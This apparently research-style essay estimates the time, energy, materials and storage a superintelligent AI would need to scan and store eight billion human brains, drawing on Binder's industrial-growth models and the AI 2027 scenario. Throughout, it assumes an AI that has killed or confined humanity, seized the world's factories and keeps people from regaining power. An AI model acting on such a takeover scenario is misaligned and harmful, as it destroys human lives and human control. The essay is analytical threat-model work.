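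The minimum time for chemical preparation is less definite, but it looks more like a few days than the several weeks Binder calls a "hard floor", at least for mapping wiring without many rounds of molecular labels. Soaking time is roughly proportional to the square of a slice's thickness, so slices 10 micrometres thick would soak about 25 times as fast as the 50-micrometre slices used for LICONN. Gels would still need time to set and proteins would need time to break down, and thinner slices would mean more cuts for software to trace fibres across.

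### Taking the tissue apart

Binder thinks a superintelligent system probably couldn't find a fundamentally better way to scan brains. Any method must collect petabytes of information about one individual, spread through 1.2 litres of tissue in features about 15 nanometres wide. He admits that he hasn't tried hard to think of alternatives, and he dismisses tiny robots with little discussion.

His argument is strong against scanning a living brain from outside, where all the information has to pass through intact tissue, but much weaker against scanning a dead one. If a machine can divide the dead tissue into a million pieces, it can read them all at once, so the amount of information doesn't set a minimum time.

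The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the extreme version of this in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "disassemblers", molecular machines that would take an object apart a few atoms at a time and record its structure. Ralph Merkle later proposed analysing a frozen brain this way to repair it, and Robert Freitas has written detailed plans for using medical nanorobots to revive preserved patients. Their main evidence that molecular machines can work is that cells already use enzymes to cut and join particular molecules, and bacteria copy themselves using such machinery.

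Judging by size and speed alone, microscopic machines could scan a preserved brain within days. If a laboratory cut the brain into cubes 1 millimetre wide, the cubes would have a total surface area of 7.2 square metres. About 7 trillion machines, each 1 micrometre wide, could cover that surface side by side, and their combined volume would be about 7 millilitres. If each machine recorded and removed a thousand 10-nanometre voxels a second, they would finish in about two days.

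Energy wouldn't prevent this. Breaking one strong chemical bond for every atom in the brain would take about 21 kilowatt-hours, and the machines could use less by lifting many molecules out whole. Data would be harder to handle, because at two bytes per voxel the machines would produce more than 10¹⁷ bits a second, several times what a large data centre's internal network carries. They would have to compress their measurements or work more slowly.

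None of this shows that anyone can build the machines. Digestive enzymes take tissue apart easily, but without recording where anything was. A disassembler would have to recognise thousands of kinds of molecule, many of them bound together by fixative, while tracking its own position to within a few nanometres. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a programmable machine that does this for even a speck of tissue.

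If a machine dismantled a cube of fixed brain one micrometre wide and produced a map matching an electron microscope's, that would be a good reason to drop Binder's scepticism. The case for disassembly would be much weaker if a superintelligent system with good laboratories worked on the problem for years without success. For now, it is safer to treat disassembly as possible but unproven, and to base estimates on improved microscopes.

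### How fast machines could multiply

The number of microscopes and robots depends on the industry that makes them. The doubling time of an industry, or of a stock of machines, is how long it takes to double in size. Ten doublings multiply its size by about a thousand.

Today's world economy doubles roughly every 20 years. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent systems convert existing factories to make robots, much as governments converted car factories to make aircraft in the Second World War. The robots then help build better factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a fully robotic economy could at first double in about a year, partly because a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than about a year. They expect later generations to be faster, since some plants and insects multiply within weeks. Their most extreme example is imagined artificial algae that spread across the oceans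 and double twice a day.

They say they basically agree with how Forethought, a research organisation, treats the subject. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a progression from AI-directed human workers to autonomous robot factories, and eventually to nanotechnology. The comparisons with living things show that fast replication is physically possible, but they give much less evidence about how soon an industry that makes microscopes could match it.

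Binder bases his estimate on US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the equipment and buildings each one holds. He replaces human labour with robots and computer chips, then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, output doubles about once a year. A version in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes construction delays but runs factories at emergency levels of use. It gives growth of 0.68 a year, so output doubles in ln 2 / 0.68, or about 1.02 years.

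The economy grows so much more slowly now because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and extra factories would have no workers. Reinvesting only half of output would still double the economy every 20 months. An AI that had killed or confined everyone could reinvest nearly all output.

| Doubling time | What it assumes | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Today's world economy | 200 years |
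| Almost 2 years | Full automation with electricity replacing fossil fuels, at today's costs | Almost 20 years |
| 1 year | Full automation with 2017 American methods | 10 years |
| 16 days | A minimal solar grid, limited only by energy | 5 months |
| Half a day | The artificial algae in *AI 2027* | 5 days |

The annual figure applies to an economy that already has the right mix of machines, and growth is slower until then. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double. Electricity doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. *AI 2027* describes a faster transition, in which production reaches a million robots a month one year after superintelligence arrives.

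### Energy, materials and heat

Energy is the tightest limit in Binder's calculations. A power plant's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as its construction used, and this limits how fast plants can supply the energy to build more. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. A growing fleet of such panels could double no faster than every ln 2 × 10 days, or about seven days, even if energy were the only constraint.

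Present solar plants last for decades but take about a year or more to generate as much energy as was used to build them. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a system that has to last only one year. Its panels are plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, stapled to the ground. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. Adding the energy needed to build the factories, along with supply-chain delays, gives a minimum doubling time of 16 days. Across four designs, with delays of up to twelve days at each step of the supply chain, the minimum ranges from about ten days to a month.

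Those 16 days are a limit on the power supply, not a forecast for the whole economy. Binder thinks robots and chips could take longer to reproduce because they need long supply chains and precise manufacturing. Parts of the power system are also unproven. The batteries, for example, need a catalyst that lasts a year, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Nanotechnology would face the same burden of storing and moving power, though Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if it could do everything locally.

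Raw materials seem unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's model, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. In the solar design, known reserves of iodine and caesium run short at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present power use. Seawater contains far more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

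Land is a firmer limit. Covering all of it with Binder's panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times present energy use, so there is room for only about eight doublings. Do the Math, a physics blog, estimates 7,000 terawatts. Reaching the limit would take a little over eight years at one doubling a year, but under five months at one every 16 days.

Waste heat would become a problem at about the same scale. A hundredfold increase in power use would release 1,800 terawatts, or 3.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less heat than nuclear or fossil fuel plants, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. An AI with no living people to look after might tolerate a much hotter planet.

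### The dispute over explosive growth

Most economists don't expect anything like this. Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, cites their forecasts, slowing innovation, and technologies already too efficient to improve by orders of magnitude. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises the economic models behind many predictions of explosive growth, in which growth speeds up as a larger economy produces more ideas. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that such models predict acceleration if AI automates all labour, but adds that bottlenecks outside the models are plausible.

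Binder's annual doubling avoids part of this criticism because it assumes no new ideas, only more copies of existing machines. But it also assumes that AI and robots can do every job in the supply chain at a reasonable cost. Replying to comments as djbinder, he accepts that growth could slow sharply if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing power as he assumes, though he expects that requirement to fall quickly.

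Nobody has demonstrated an industry that reproduces itself without people. The idea is less speculative than a self-copying nanorobot, because the existing economy already replaces and expands its own machines, but it relies on human workers for countless tasks that aren't automated. Binder argues that a few such tasks would limit growth less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could move to it from the other 19, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument assumes plenty of willing workers, so it fails in *AI 2027* after mid-2030, when nobody is left to do the remaining tasks.

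A reader commenting on Forethought's interview with Binder fairly points out that Binder's analysis shows an explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Laws, public opposition and people's wish to consume could slow growth. These obstacles would matter much less to an AI that had already taken control, but missing skills and broken supply chains would matter just as much.

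Sceptics would find it hard to explain away robot production that doubled every year for several years while the number of factory workers fell, or a group of mines and factories that replaced nearly all its own equipment without human help. Conversely, Binder's estimate would look far too fast if robots became cheap and capable but a few tasks, such as building chipmaking tools or repairing unusual faults, still needed people ten years later.

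Until such evidence exists, a doubling time of one to two years is the most defensible assumption for a fully automated industry. Doubling within weeks would require redesigning nearly everything the industry makes, including its robots and chips. So far, Binder has worked through only the power supply in detail.

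## How long would it take to scan eight billion brains?

An industry that could scan one human brain a year would have to double in size about 33 times before it could scan eight billion a year. That would take 33 years if it doubled every year, and less than three if it doubled every month. Faster microscopes would shorten the wait, but microscope speed may not be the main limit on Earth. With present technology, storing all the images would take far more material than building the microscopes, and tracing the neurons would take far more energy than imaging them.

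### 130 trillion microscopes

One microscope would take about 16,000 years to scan one brain using the untested combination of LICONN's chemistry and faster optics. Scanning eight billion brains in one year would therefore require about 130 trillion microscopes, or 16,000 for each person. Electron microscopes would take even longer. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 of them would need a decade to scan one human brain, which is equivalent to 300,000 years for a single microscope.

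If each light microscope weighed 100 kilograms, about as much as a large refrigerator, the microscopes for one person would weigh 1,600 tonnes, and those for everyone would weigh 13 trillion tonnes. The World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026) puts the world's crude steel output in 2025 at 1.85 billion tonnes, so the microscopes would weigh about as much as 7,000 years of steel production at that rate. This comparison understates the difficulty, because lenses, lasers and cameras are much harder to make than steel.

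Energy for manufacturing would also run short. Steelmakers use about 21 gigajoules per tonne, according to the World Steel Association, so making 13 trillion tonnes of steel would take about 450 times the world's annual energy supply. That supply was just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*.

A longer schedule helps only up to a point, because microscopes wear out. If each one lasted ten years, the job would use up 13 trillion of them however slowly it went. Building that many would take about 700 years of steel production, unless the AI recycled the old ones. Scanning everyone with copies of present designs would therefore require a much larger economy.

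### Thirty-three doublings

A stock of 16,000 microscopes could scan one brain a year. Scanning capacity doubles each time the stock doubles, so reaching eight billion brains a year would take 32.9 doublings (log₂(8 × 10⁹)). Making each microscope ten times as fast would remove about 3.3 of those doublings (log₂ 10). The table gives the time an industry would need to grow this much.

| Doubling time | No gain in speed (33 doublings) | 10 times as fast (30) | 100 times (26) | 1,000 times (23) | 1 million times (13) |
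|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 66 years | 59 years | 53 years | 46 years | 26 years |
| 1 year | 33 years | 30 years | 26 years | 23 years | 13 years |
| 1 month | 2.7 years | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 week | 7.6 months | 6.8 months | 6.0 months | 5.3 months | 3.0 months |

The imagined microscope that images a trillion voxels a second would provide roughly a thousandfold gain. That would save ten years if industry doubled every year, but only ten weeks if it doubled every week, so better instruments matter most if industry grows slowly. The table also assumes that a faster microscope takes no more material or labour to build than a slow one.

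The industry would scan brains as it grew, so it would finish soon after reaching full capacity, or slightly before. With a doubling time of *T* years, it would have scanned (*T* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*T*) − 1) brains after *t* years. If growth continued to the end and the microscopes never got faster, scanning all eight billion brains would take about 32 years with yearly doubling, 3 years with monthly doubling or 9 months with weekly doubling.

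Most people would have to wait for nearly all of that time, because an industry that doubles steadily does half of its total work during the last doubling and all but a thousandth during the last ten doublings. With yearly doubling, the AI would scan only about one person in a thousand in the first 22 years.

*AI 2027* allows about five years between the mass deaths in mid-2030 and its description of the memory bank in 2035. An industry would have to double every eight weeks to fit 33 doublings into that time.

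The figure of 33 doublings is pessimistic for an AI that already controls the world's factories, because it starts from only one brain a year. If the factories in *AI 2027* made a million microscopes a month instead of a million robots, after a year they would have enough to scan 750 brains annually, which is nine or ten doublings above that starting point. All the steel made in 2025 would be enough for about 18 billion microscopes, which could scan 1.2 million brains a year.

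An AI could therefore achieve up to 20 of the 33 doublings by converting existing industry, which might be much faster than expanding the whole economy. The other 13 would need an economy larger than today's. At one doubling a year, those would take 13 years, or about three if the microscopes were a thousand times as fast. This assumes that nearly all of the world's steel goes into microscopes. If only 1% did, the economy would have to double almost seven more times.

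Molecular machines that took the tissue apart, if anyone could build them, would nearly eliminate the problem of material. By the earlier estimate, about 7 millilitres of them could record a brain in two days. To record eight billion brains in a year, the AI would need 44 million sets in constant use, with a total volume of about 310 cubic metres, roughly the size of a house. Scanning this way would still produce as much data as scanning with microscopes.

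### Storing the scans

Raw images of one brain at 10-nanometre resolution take up about 2.4 zettabytes, so images of all eight billion brains would take up about 2 × 10³¹ bytes. A list of synapses would be far smaller, at one to a few petabytes per person, or about 10²⁵ bytes in total. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 1 petabyte to 100 exabytes for a stored human connectome, depending on compression.

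*Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 1,645 exabytes of hard disks and 1,000 exabytes of flash memory in 2025, and 177 exabytes of tape in 2024. The total is about 2.8 zettabytes a year, enough to store the raw images of one person's brain. The table compares different kinds of record with that output.

| What the AI keeps | Per person | For eight billion people | Time to make the storage at current output |
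|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 2.4 zettabytes | 1.9 × 10³¹ bytes | 7 billion years |
| Images compressed 128-fold | 19 exabytes | 1.5 × 10²⁹ bytes | 53 million years |
| List of synapses | 1 petabyte | 8 × 10²⁴ bytes | 2,800 years |
| A tenth of that list, if the rest is predictable | 0.1 petabytes | 8 × 10²³ bytes | 280 years |
| Information learned in a lifetime, at ten bits a second | 4 gigabytes | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ bytes | 4 days |

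The last row is tempting, but nobody knows how to extract those gigabytes from a brain without first recording its synapses.

Storing the raw images would take more material than building the microscopes. A 30-terabyte hard disk weighs about 0.7 kilograms, so one person's raw images would need 56,000 tonnes of disks, 35 times the weight of that person's 16,000 microscopes. Compression would reduce this to about 440 tonnes. A petabyte map of one brain would need only 23 kilograms of disks. Maps of all eight billion brains would need about 190 million tonnes, equal to a tenth of the world's annual steel output.

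Storage for the maps might be affordable. At the 2025 prices that Lauhoff and Shahidi give, a petabyte costs about $15,000 on hard disk or $2,000 on tape, although the tape price assumes the data can be compressed. Annual production would still have to double 11 or 12 times before one year's output could hold all the maps. Flash shipments have doubled about every two and a half years since 2012, and at that rate the increase would take nearly 30 years.

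DNA is far more compact. At two bits per base, a gram of single-stranded DNA could in theory hold about 450 exabytes. Everyone's maps would fit in 18 kilograms of DNA, and everyone's raw images in 42,000 tonnes. A practical system would need several times as much for spare copies and error correction.

Writing the DNA is the hard part. To finish the maps in a year, machines would have to join about 10¹⁸ bases a second in the right order. Lauhoff and Shahidi call DNA storage slow and expensive, and see no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash within ten years. They work in IBM's tape storage business, so they have some reason to favour tape, and they don't consider what a superintelligent system might invent. Copying an existing strand, which cells do quickly and using few resources, is much easier than writing a new one.

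### Energy for imaging and tracing

Scanning everyone in a year would take 130 trillion of these microscopes. If each used 1 kilowatt, together they would use about 130,000 terawatts, or about three-quarters of the power in the sunlight reaching the Earth (about 174,000 terawatts). The world's energy supply averages about 19 terawatts.

The physical minimum is far lower. At the minimum energies worked out earlier for a single brain, the light needed to image everyone would take about 144 exajoules, a quarter of the world's annual energy supply. Electron beams would need less than four hours' worth of that supply.

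Tracing the neurons takes even more energy with current software. *Flood-Filling Networks* (Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that used 4.6 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations to segment a block of songbird brain measuring 520 by 520 by 256 voxels, or about 70 million operations per voxel. A simpler network used 1.4 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 million per voxel.

Flood-filling takes so much computation because the network processes each voxel many times. Its field of view measures 33 by 33 by 17 voxels but moves by at most 8 voxels sideways or 4 in depth, so each voxel can fall within about 70 views. The extra computation improved accuracy, and in tests by Januszewski and colleagues, flood-filling did substantially better than a conventional method based on cell boundaries.

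At 70 million operations per voxel, processing one human brain would take about 8 × 10²⁸ operations. A chip that performed a trillion operations per joule, close to the peak efficiency of Nvidia's H100, would use about 22 billion kilowatt-hours. Schons's more recent figures for mouse brains imply 2.4 million to 4.8 million GPU-years for a human brain, or 15 billion to 29 billion kilowatt-hours at 700 watts per chip, which agrees with this estimate.

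Flood-filling would use 6.4 × 10²⁶ joules for eight billion brains, which is about a million years of the world's energy supply or 116 years of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. The simpler network would need about three and a half years of that sunlight, but it would probably leave more errors to correct.

Both the software and the chips could become far more efficient. Software could examine thick branches at low resolution and reserve detailed analysis for the thinnest axons. Current chips use hundreds of millions of times more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit, though each operation involves many bits. If better software and chips together made tracing a million times as efficient, tracing everyone would use about as much energy as the world now supplies in a year.

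An AI could also leave the Earth to get more energy. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so two seconds of its output would be enough to trace everyone's neurons, even with software from 2016. Equipment that captured a millionth of that output could supply the energy in about three weeks. Building the equipment would take many doublings of its own, but an AI that meant to expand into space would presumably build it anyway.

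### What runs out first

The next table shows what the AI would need to finish in one year with the microscopes, software and chips described above. It compares each requirement with world production in 2025 and gives the number of times that production would have to double.

| Requirement | Multiple of 2025 production | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for raw images | 7 billion | 33 |
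| Storage for compressed images | 53 million | 26 |
| Energy for tracing by flood-filling | 1.1 million | 20 |
| Energy for tracing with the simpler network | 32,000 | 15 |
| Material for microscopes, compared with steel | 7,000 | 13 |
| Energy for running microscopes | 6,700 | 13 |
| Storage for lists of synapses | 2,800 | 11 |

Storage runs out first if the AI keeps the images. If it deletes them, computing is the main shortage, mostly because of the electricity it uses. Machines and the energy to run them come next. Storage for the finished maps is the easiest requirement to meet.

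Growth in energy production could not supply enough energy on Earth by itself. Covering all the land with solar panels would provide about 330 times the energy the world uses now, which is only eight doublings of current use. Even with all that energy, finishing in a year would require the microscopes to become about 20 times as efficient, and either flood-filling to become about 3,000 times as efficient or the simpler network 100 times. It seems plausible that a superintelligent system could achieve these gains, since present equipment is so far from its physical limits, but nobody has shown how.

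### Scanning fewer people or saving less

Scanning one person in a thousand would remove ten doublings, the same as making every microscope a thousand times as fast. It would still record eight million people. *AI 2027* mentions "future study" as one reason for keeping the scans, and a sample would serve that purpose well. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point. But a sample would not help an AI that wanted the option of reviving everyone.

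A sample could also reduce the risk of deleting images too early. An AI could keep the images for a few thousand people and only the maps for everyone else. Compressed images of 10,000 people would fill about 1.9 × 10²³ bytes, a small fraction of the storage needed for everyone's maps. But if the images revealed something important that the maps left out, it could be added to the other people's records only if some of their tissue remained.

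Deleting images would save storage only if the AI traced neurons almost as fast as it imaged them. On a one-year schedule, the compressed images produced every 28 minutes would take up as much storage as everyone's finished maps, so a one-day delay in processing them would require about 50 times that storage. Software could trace the neuron fragments in each small block, delete the images and join the fragments later, but it could then no longer check a doubtful join against the original images.

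Physicists already discard data in a similar way. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider can produce about a petabyte a second, which filtering and compression inside the detectors reduce to about 50 terabytes. But physicists there know fairly well which collisions interest them, while neuroscientists don't yet know which details of a synapse they can safely discard.

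Coarser images would save time, storage and computing. Doubling the width of each voxel from 10 to 20 nanometres, the upper end of the usual range for tracing, cuts the number of voxels to an eighth and removes three doublings. Protein barcodes, if they were in place before death, would allow voxels with about 40 times the volume of LICONN's and remove about five doublings, although the extra rounds of imaging would offset part of this saving.

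Leaving out the cerebellum would shorten the scan by only about a tenth, because scanning time depends on volume. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons but only about a tenth of its volume. Recording only what differs between people would save storage, as in the table above, but hardly any scanning time.

### Preserving now and scanning later

An AI that preserved every brain first could scan them at whatever pace its industry allowed. Spreading the scans over 100 years instead of one helps as much as making the microscopes 100 times as fast, and removes six or seven doublings. With software and chips a thousand times as efficient as today's, tracing everyone over 1,000 years would take about 20 terawatts, roughly the world's present energy supply. The brains would probably need cold storage to last that long.

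Preserved tissue also takes up much less space than the scan data. A preserved brain occupies about 2 litres, while the disks for its raw images would weigh 56,000 tonnes. The AI could image one batch of brains, trace the neurons and delete the images before starting the next batch, so it would store only a tiny share of the images at once. If early scans failed to record an important molecule, the AI could change the method for the remaining brains.

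Waiting also adds little to the total time when industry is growing quickly. Scanning one brain in the first year would use all of a very small industry's capacity, but after 30 yearly doublings it would use about a billionth. An AI in no hurry could therefore use its early resources for growth and leave almost all the scanning until the end.

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, thinks scanning brains would take a lot of resources for a very young AI, so it might have to keep people alive until a later stage, when it would also have less use for their atoms. As an intermediate option between storing data and preserving the Earth, he proposes a space station with an apartment for each person. He estimates it would take about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, a billionth of the Earth's volume.

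That works out at 125 cubic metres of material per person. Someone who replied to Turchin thought that preserving brains with cold or chemicals would be very cheap by comparison. This seems right, since a stored brain takes up about 1/60,000 of the space of the material for one apartment. But people could also stay on Earth. Supplying the world with energy at its current rate of use for 33 years would take about 2 × 10²² joules, or 0.5% of the energy needed to image everyone with the 16,000-scope-year method. Looking after people until the equipment improves would therefore use far less energy than scanning them immediately with poor equipment.

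Even if the AI looked after people during a 33-year wait, about two billion would die at today's death rate, and it would have to preserve their brains as they died. Births at today's rate would add more than four billion people, but scanning them would require less than one extra doubling of the scanning industry. The AI would also have to stop people from regaining power or hiding from it throughout the wait.

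Turchin's suggestion fits Greenblatt's account, in which the AI gathers people while they are alive, but it can't work in *AI 2027*, where nearly everyone dies before the scanning starts.
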